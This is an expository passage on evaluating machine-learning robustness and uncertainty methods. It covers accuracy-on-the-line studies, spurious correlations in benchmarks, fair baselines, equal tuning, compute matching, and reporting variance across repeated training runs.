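Effective robustness is useful only if ordinary models follow a predictable curve. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely this holds, using more than 3,000 models ranging from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern networks. They rescaled the accuracies so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more, then plotted accuracy on shifted data against accuracy on the original data. On many datasets, the models fell close to a straight line. R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for ImageNetV2, 0.984 for FMoW's satellite images and 0.990 for CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog. On CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the same line.

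Miller and colleagues also found exceptions to this pattern, so a developer can't always choose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy and use shifted data only to measure the drop. For the animal photographs in iWildCam, R² was 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for those trained from scratch. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on slides from a new hospital. The spread remained wide after averaging each model over ten training runs.

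The rule also covers only accuracy. Temperature scaling changes a model's confidence but not its place on the line, so its place is weak evidence of whether that confidence is trustworthy.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) later showed on several datasets that this relation can reverse. They also point out that many studies use in-distribution accuracy to decide which models to keep. Where the relation is inverse, these studies discard the models that do best under shift before testing them.

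In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) deliberately reversed the positive correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy under shift. They coloured handwritten digits so that colour partly predicted the label, gave some training images wrong labels, and trained networks until they fitted every training label. In the shifted test data, the link between colour and label was weaker. Networks that were more accurate in-distribution were also more accurate under shift when few training labels were wrong, but less accurate under shift when many were wrong.

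The proposed explanation is that a network can fit a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the image. Relying on these details does little harm on in-distribution data, but a shift can change them. More training data may not help, because it brings more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with linear models, adding noisy data raised accuracy on in-distribution data but lowered it on shifted data.

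More than 400 networks gave the same result when trained on satellite images with a misleading link between region and label. The reversal appeared when the networks memorised noisy labels. It disappeared when the labels were clean, or when early stopping or other limits on training prevented full memorisation. This is good evidence that the reversal can happen, but weaker evidence that it happens often, because both datasets contained an artificial link between the label and the colour or region, as well as added label noise. The noise rate for the satellite images was 0.5, far higher than a carefully labelled dataset should have.

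### Tests that leave shortcuts intact

Another objection is that the line may reflect the choice of test sets. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes *diversity shift*, where the test contains kinds of input absent from training, from *correlation shift*, where a misleading association in the training data weakens or reverses. A test with only diversity shift may never penalise a model for relying on such an association.

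Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. A network can learn to rely on the tube. If most collapsed-lung images at the test hospital also show tubes, the network will do well there but miss collapsed lungs in patients without a tube, including those not yet diagnosed.

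Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, worked out when a shift can reveal that a model relies on spurious features. Under their conditions, in-distribution and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined do show one, so they call these benchmarks misspecified for this purpose. In the later version of the paper, they suggest looking for data from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how the spurious features relate to the label.

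The argument is convincing for claims about shortcuts, but the benchmarks can still be useful. If new hospitals resemble the test hospital, including in their use of chest tubes, the measured accuracy may be a fair forecast of accuracy there, though it gives no reason to think that the network relies on the lungs themselves. A weak correlation also does not prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, since chance differences between training runs can weaken it too. Where the shortcut is known, it is better to test for it directly, for example with images of collapsed lungs without tubes and healthy lungs with them.

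A benchmark may show a strong positive correlation between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on shifted data even when the correlation is negative for many of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, built a method to search for such images. In one example, they trained 1,800 models on chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 across the whole test set but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000 images, about 77% of the total. Models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs.

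A search for negative correlations could pick out mislabelled images, since a better model disagrees with wrong labels more often. But mislabelling is unlikely to explain a subset containing three-quarters of a test set, and the researchers also checked their subsets on models not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept the positive correlation. The problem varies greatly between datasets. In PACS, where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons must classify sketches, the largest clearly negative subset contained only 6% of the images. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy for meaningful groups, such as patients with each condition, as well as the average.

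### From one shifted test set to another

Many papers support a claim of robustness with a single shifted test set. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) examined whether success on one such set goes with success on others. They fine-tuned two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained each model on at most 128 examples from one dataset, SNLI or MNLI, and during training they repeatedly tested it on that dataset and seven others.

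Accuracy on all the test sets tends to rise as a model learns the task, so the raw scores would be correlated anyway. To remove this effect, the researchers fitted a curve for each shifted set that predicted its accuracy from accuracy on the training dataset's own test data. They then correlated the differences between actual and predicted accuracy, a measure similar to effective robustness, between pairs of shifted sets. If robustness were one general ability, these differences should rise and fall together. The correlations showed no consistent pattern. The same two sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models showed no clearer trend.

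Relying on one shifted set can mislead. OPT with 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on SNLI, averaged 96.1% on SNLI and 86.0% on MNLI, a shifted set for this model. On PAWS, another shifted set, whose sentence pairs have many words in common, it averaged 49.7%, where chance is 50%. A paper that tested only on MNLI would have reported that the model generalises well.

The correlations are harder to interpret than these scores. They compare points within training runs, so they do not directly show whether a method that helps on one test set also helps on others. When a model stays near chance on a test, as OPT did on PAWS, small changes in its score are mostly noise and should not correlate with anything. The study also covers only one task and models of up to 32 billion parameters.

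Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested whether accuracy on shifted datasets reflects known model failures. They studied models that answer questions by picking out a passage of text, and measured how much each relied on five documented shortcuts, such as choosing words near those that also appear in the question. They then compared the ranking of models by this reliance with their rankings by accuracy on several datasets. The in-distribution accuracy ranking agreed fairly well with the shortcut ranking, with a Kendall's τ of 0.70. On shifted data, τ was above 0.8 for TriviaQA, but only 0.25 for SearchQA and 0.09 for NaturalQuestions.

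A badly chosen shifted set can therefore be less informative than no shifted set. One reason may be that the datasets share shortcuts, since models trained on the supposedly shifted sets picked up many of the same ones. Averaging over all five shifted sets gave a τ of 0.76, better than the in-distribution test but worse than TriviaQA alone. Using several sets is still safer when you don't know in advance which one is informative.

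### Practical tasks and use after deployment

Success on a benchmark may also fail to carry over when developers retrain a model for a practical task. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) fine-tuned 19 network designs with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six tasks, such as grading eye disease and identifying diseased cassava leaves. Among designs above 70% on ImageNet, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy was associated with a gain of about 0.05 points or less on four of the tasks. The gains were larger for classifying animals in camera-trap images (0.11 points) and proteins in cells (0.29 points).

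The tasks still left room for improvement. On the eye-disease task, better image augmentation alone raised the score by 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors' grades, and the winner of a public competition scored well above Fang and colleagues' own networks. Fang and colleagues' result is compatible with the straight lines Miller and colleagues found, because Miller and colleagues tested models on new images of familiar categories without retraining, whereas Fang and colleagues trained each network on the new task. ImageNet accuracy can therefore predict accuracy on ImageNetV2 well and still be a poor way to choose a network for screening eyes.

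Even a test on the right task may not separate good models from bad ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe how one training procedure can produce several models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently in use. The ordinary test gives no reason to prefer one model over another, so the choice is effectively random. On Camelyon17, for example, the models that tied at 95% ranged from useless to excellent at the new hospital.

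These comparisons show that benchmark results often fail to carry over to other data. But they all use stored datasets, so they do not measure how well a benchmark score predicts errors once a system is in use. Stored data also leave out much of what happens in a clinic. Taori and colleagues cite a trial deployment of a network that screened retina photographs, after which observers concluded that laboratory accuracy did not show how the network would perform in the "chaos of a real-world environment".

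Once a system is in use, correct answers are often slow or expensive to get, so an operator may want to estimate accuracy from the model's outputs. Yu and colleagues tested ten ways to do this on 1,444 models. One method sets a confidence threshold on validation data and takes the share of new inputs above it as the estimated accuracy. The rank correlation between its estimates and the models' true accuracy was 0.95 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.99 on ImageNetV2, but only 0.30 on images from Camelyon17's new hospital and 0.05 on chest X-rays of women with disease. Another method, based on how often models agree, had correlations of 0.99 on the corrupted images and −0.64 on Camelyon17, where it tended to rank the worse models higher.

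These estimates failed on some of the medical data where an unnoticed fall in accuracy would matter most. A hospital therefore needs doctors to check the model's predictions on a random sample of its own recent cases, including high-confidence predictions, and to repeat the check when its scanners or patient population change.

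## Comparing methods fairly: baselines, tuning and repeated runs

A hospital usually has to choose a method from published comparisons before it can check that method on its own cases. Even with suitable metrics and test data, a method can score better in a comparison because it had better settings, more computation or a lucky training run. To avoid this, researchers should choose strong baselines, give every method equal tuning and computation, and keep the shifted test data out of the tuning. They should also repeat the training runs and report how much the results vary.

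### Strong baselines

A baseline is an existing method that a new one should beat. If researchers train it badly, almost any new method will look like an improvement. Nado, Band and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Baselines*, cite several reviews of earlier research in which a simple method worked best, which the original experiments had missed because of flawed protocols or too little tuning. Ashukha and colleagues found that the published training settings they reused left all their CIFAR networks undertrained, so they trained the networks for longer before comparing methods.

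Differences in code also made it hard to compare methods fairly. According to the README of Google's *Uncertainty Baselines*, most existing implementations were one-off experiments for a single paper. Even on standard tasks, projects differed in network design, settings or data preparation, so a new method could beat a published baseline score only because its developers had prepared the images differently.

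Researchers at Google and several universities wrote the Uncertainty Baselines library to address both problems. Each experiment combines a model, a training dataset and a set of metrics. For example, a user can train a ResNet-50 network on retina photographs and measure its accuracy, calibration, selective prediction and speed. The code for each experiment is largely self-contained, so a researcher can copy it and change only the part under study. In 2021 the library had 83 baselines, covering 19 methods and 9 tasks with image, text or tabular data. The methods were spread unevenly across tasks, with only three for a task on classifying requests to a dialogue system.

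Most new methods should be compared with at least two baselines, a single temperature-scaled network and a deep ensemble. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) still rate deep ensembles as the gold standard. They also place some methods that need only one pass through a single network in the top tier for detecting inputs from unknown classes, so a paper on low-compute detection should include one of these as a third baseline.

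Readers can check a baseline against the scores other papers report for the same network and dataset. A score well below the usual one suggests that the baseline was poorly trained.

### Equal tuning

Researchers have to choose some settings before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. Nado and colleagues documented their procedure for diabetic retinopathy, a task in which a model estimates the probability of eye disease from a retina photograph:

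1. They ran 50 trials with settings spread over wide ranges.
2. They narrowed the ranges by hand around the better results and ran 50 more trials.
3. They kept the settings with the highest validation AUC in the second round. AUC here measures how well the model ranks diseased eyes above healthy ones.
4. They retrained the model with those settings on the training and validation data together.

The main strength of this protocol is that another researcher can give a new method the same 100 trials. But equal numbers of trials do not guarantee equal tuning. Fifty trials cover the possibilities for two settings much more thoroughly than for five, and narrowing the ranges by hand may favour the method that the researcher knows best. AUC depends only on the order of the predicted probabilities, so the settings with the highest AUC may give badly calibrated probabilities. The last step leaves no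 validation data for temperature scaling, so anyone who needs it has to set some data aside first or split the test set as Ashukha and colleagues recommend.

Nado and colleagues refer readers to each method's own paper for tuning details on five other image and text benchmarks. Nado and Tran (2021) announced the library in *Baselines for Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning*, where they wrote that every baseline had been extensively tuned. At that time they had released the full tuning results and trained models only for diabetic retinopathy, so outsiders could not check the other tasks as closely.

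Unequal tuning can create a lead from chance alone. Suppose all settings of two methods are equally good, and measured scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of 50 trials will score about 2.2 points above the true value, and the best of 5 about 1.2 points. Reporting these best scores gives the method with more trials a lead of about one point. Scoring the chosen settings on fresh data removes that lead, but when some settings really are better, the method with more trials is still more likely to find them.

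A paper should state the number of tuning trials, the hyperparameter ranges and the selection rule for every method. If it tunes the new method but leaves the baselines at their default settings, the comparison may be unfair.

### Keeping shifted test data out of tuning

The same applies to shifted data. If researchers try 50 settings and keep the one that scores best on ImageNet-C, part of that score is luck, and the setting may suit only ImageNet-C's corruptions. The score is then a poor guide to how the method handles shifts it wasn't tuned for.

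Tuning only on in-distribution data is also a problem because it can discard the models that do best under shift, as Teney and colleagues found. Researchers can avoid both problems by tuning on one kind of shift and testing on another, for example by using slides from different hospitals for each. The Torch-Uncertainty library (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for unknown-class inputs, with fixed validation and test splits taken from an earlier benchmark.

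Deciding when to stop training is also a form of tuning. Lafage and colleagues show that one image-labelling network scored best on different metrics at different points in training, and their library can save the best version for each metric. This is useful for studying trade-offs, but a paper that takes accuracy from one saved version and calibration from another reports a combination of results that no single version achieved. Readers should check whether a paper states which data were used to choose the settings and the stopping point. If it mentions no validation data, the researchers may have used the test data both to make these choices and to evaluate the model.

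### Shared tools for scoring

Once the settings are final, the same code should score every model. Uncertainty Baselines passes its saved models to a separate library, Google Research's *Robustness Metrics*, which has three groups of tests:

- *Generalisation to shifted data* covers objects that a person would still recognise, seen from a new viewpoint or in a new setting.
- *Stability* is whether predictions and probabilities stay the same when an input changes slightly in a natural way. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly stable, so this result means little without accuracy.
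- *Uncertainty* includes how well the predicted probabilities match what happens.

To use the library, a researcher writes a short file with a function that returns the model's predictions and, if necessary, a second function that prepares the inputs. A single command can then compute, for example, accuracy on ImageNet, NLL on ImageNetV2 and ECE on ImageNet-A. The library accepts any model that produces logits, including models written in other software, but its built-in datasets contain only images.

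Neither Google library shows much sign of active development. OpenTrain's *Uncertainty Baselines* page dates that library's last code change to 2 February 2026, but the change may have been only an automatic update. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, counted 122 open issues for the library in April 2025. The library's README warned that it had no stable version and that its interfaces might change. The recommended citation for Robustness Metrics gives version 0.0.1, from 2020. Both libraries are still useful as reference code, but new users should check that the code runs with current software.

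Torch-Uncertainty, a more recent alternative, covers six families of methods, 26 metrics and 27 datasets, with one shared training and testing routine for each type of task. This makes it easy to combine methods, for example by building an ensemble of dropout networks. Lafage and colleagues acknowledge that it specialises in computer vision. They also left out methods based on Gaussian processes, which are hard to scale to large models. Uncertainty Baselines includes one such method, so Torch-Uncertainty does not fully replace it.

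### Matching computation

An ensemble of ten networks may beat a single network only because it uses ten times the computation. Methods also differ in how much computation they need for training and for prediction. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network but may run it 100 times for each prediction, while an ensemble of five trains five networks and runs each once.

Ashukha and colleagues proposed a common scale, the *deep ensemble equivalent* score, which is the number of separately trained networks whose averaged predictions would match a method's log-likelihood after temperature scaling of both. They interpolate between ensemble sizes, so the score need not be a whole number. The table gives the range of scores across the CIFAR-10 networks they tested (four designs, or two for dropout). Snapshot ensembles save copies of one network at intervals during a long training run. SWAG fits a probability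 distribution to the weights that a network passes through late in training, then draws new networks from it.

| Method | Score with 10 predictions averaged | Score with 100 predictions averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot ensemble | 2.0–4.7 | 17.2–100 |
| SWAG | 1.5–2.9 | 2.0–4.6 |
| Variational inference | 1.0–2.0 | 1.3–2.6 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1.0–1.3 | 1.1–1.4 |

Running a dropout network 100 times thus performed worse than averaging two ordinary networks. Snapshot ensembles did much better, and methods of this type matched deep ensembles with two to five times less training on the CIFAR datasets. But they needed more saved copies of the network, so predictions took up to 25 times as much computation. They suit someone who trains often and predicts rarely, while a small deep ensemble would be better for a company that serves millions of predictions a day.

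The score of 100 is suspicious because it means that about 70 snapshots of that network matched 100 separately trained networks. Ashukha and colleagues suggest that the separate networks may have needed longer training. The scale therefore depends on how well the ensembles used for comparison were trained. It also covers only in-distribution data, so it does not show how the methods compare under shift.

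Test-time augmentation performed surprisingly well on ImageNet for a method that needs only one trained network. After temperature scaling, it came close to a deep ensemble with the same number of predictions. But Lafage and colleagues found that it reduced the accuracy of a newer ImageNet network from 80.7% to 75.1%. The way each team altered the images may explain the difference, so this method needs tuning like any other.

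In the same 2025 tests, a deep ensemble of three networks raised accuracy to 82.2%. Two more efficient kinds of ensemble, which fit several small networks inside one, reached 79.2% and 80.6%, no better than the single network. On a street-scene task, one of these efficient ensembles slightly outperformed a single network but did much worse than a deep ensemble with four times as many parameters. These results support the 2020 finding that more efficient ensembles often lose much of the benefit.

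A fair comparison reports training compute, model size and the number of forward passes per prediction. Where possible, it should also include a single larger network with the same total resources, since Abe and colleagues found that such a network can match a small ensemble.

### Repeating the runs

Two training runs of the same method can give different results because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Repeating the training with different seeds shows this variation, but not the variation that comes from the particular training examples available, which can be large with small datasets.

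Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured both together. They compared six methods on one synthetic and four real regression datasets, with training sets of 30 to 500 examples. For each size they drew 50 training sets at random, trained every method on each one, and scored the models on a fixed test set with the continuous ranked probability score. The table gives their estimated probability that Monte Carlo dropout has a better average score than a deep ensemble, so values near 1 favour dropout.

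| Dataset | 30 examples | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

The ranking of the two methods reversed between 30 and 50 examples on the synthetic data, and between 100 and 200 on the energy data. A comparison using only one size or one dataset could have favored either method.

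Even when one method is clearly better on average, a single new run may not show it. With 50 training examples on the synthetic data, dropout scored 0.192 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.015 between runs. The ensemble scored 0.206, with a standard deviation of 0.017. Lower is better, so dropout led by 0.014. If someone runs each method once more, the difference between the two results will vary with a standard deviation of about √(0.015² + 0.017²) ≈ 0.023. For the better method to come out ahead 80% of the time, its true lead must be at least

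0.84 × 0.023 ≈ 0.019,

where 0.84 is the point below which 80% of a standard normal distribution lies. Dropout's lead is smaller than this, so it would win about 73% of such single comparisons. Zhan and colleagues' own calculation, which also allows for uncertainty about the averages, puts the smallest detectable lead at 0.021 and the chance of seeing dropout ahead at 72%.

Averaging several runs helps because the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. By this simple formula, dropout would have the better average about 80% of the time with two runs of each method, and about 95% of the time with eight. Training both methods on the same samples usually reduces the number of runs needed, since an unlucky sample tends to worsen both methods' results.

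The study used small training sets, and the variation shrank as they grew, with dropout's standard deviation on the synthetic data falling from 0.015 with 50 examples to 0.004 with 500. The results therefore do not invalidate comparisons on datasets the size of ImageNet. But a small spread on ordinary test data does not guarantee a small spread under shift, as the Camelyon17 models showed.

Some of the reversals may also come from the training settings, which stayed the same at every training-set size. On the robot-arm data, the ensemble's average score worsened from 0.466 with 100 examples to 0.537 with 500. More data should not normally make a well-trained method worse, so dropout may have won there partly because the ensemble was a weak baseline.

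A companion paper, *A Tale of Two Variances*, supports this suspicion. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated each experiment 50 times on six regression datasets and measured the typical error of a single run, meaning how far its score typically fell from the average. Variational inference had the largest typical error, 560.5% of the average score, on a protein dataset where a few runs failed badly. Apart from that case, the worst results came from single networks that predict both a value and its variance. On a dataset of bicycle rentals in Seoul, with 100 training examples, their typical error was 93.6%, and only 5.9% of runs came within 10% of the average. On the robot-arm data, the worst typical error was 40.4%, at 500 examples. Dropout's typical error stayed below 20% on both datasets at every training-set size.

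The single networks were least reliable at intermediate training-set sizes. On the robot-arm data, the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.05 with 50 examples to 0.34 with 500, then fell to 0.01 with 1,000. One likely cause is that the usual training loss divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so a network that predicts a large variance where it is wrong gets little correction. With a modified loss that weakens this effect, the spread shrank steadily as the data increased, but picking the best of ten runs on validation data did not produce the same steady decline. The spread had no such peaks on four classification datasets, where the networks predict no separate variance.

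The deep ensembles in both studies consist of networks with this kind of variance output, and they had similar peaks. A new method could therefore beat them easily if the comparison used the wrong training size, even with 50 repeats, because repetition makes an average more precise but does not correct a badly trained baseline.

### Reporting the spread

A score with "±" after it is ambiguous unless the paper says whether the symbol means the standard deviation or the standard error. The standard deviation describes how much single runs differ, which is what someone who will train and deploy one model needs to know. Dividing it by the square root of the number of runs gives the standard error, which describes how precisely the average is known. In the example above, dropout's standard deviation is 0.015, but its standard error over 50 runs is only 0.002, so its better average is well established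 even though a single run remains unreliable.

Papers should also report failed runs. In *Unstable Rankings*, SWAG trained successfully in only 58% of runs on the synthetic data with 30 examples, and its average score excludes the failures. Zhan and colleagues disclose this and give the success rates. Without that information, readers would not know that the score covers only successful runs.

Few groups have the compute for 50 runs of a large model. The companion paper recommends concentrating repeats at the training sizes where results vary most. It supports this with correlations above 0.96 between the variance and the error of a single run, but such correlations are almost guaranteed, because that error is essentially the standard deviation divided by the average. The advice is still sensible, and a group can follow it by making a few runs at every size and then adding more where the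 results vary most.

Many papers still omit the spread across runs. Lafage and colleagues don't report it in their main ImageNet and street-scene tables, although the street-scene figures are averages of three runs. Without it, their ImageNet accuracies of 80.67% for the single network and 80.59% for one of the more efficient ensembles are too close to rank.
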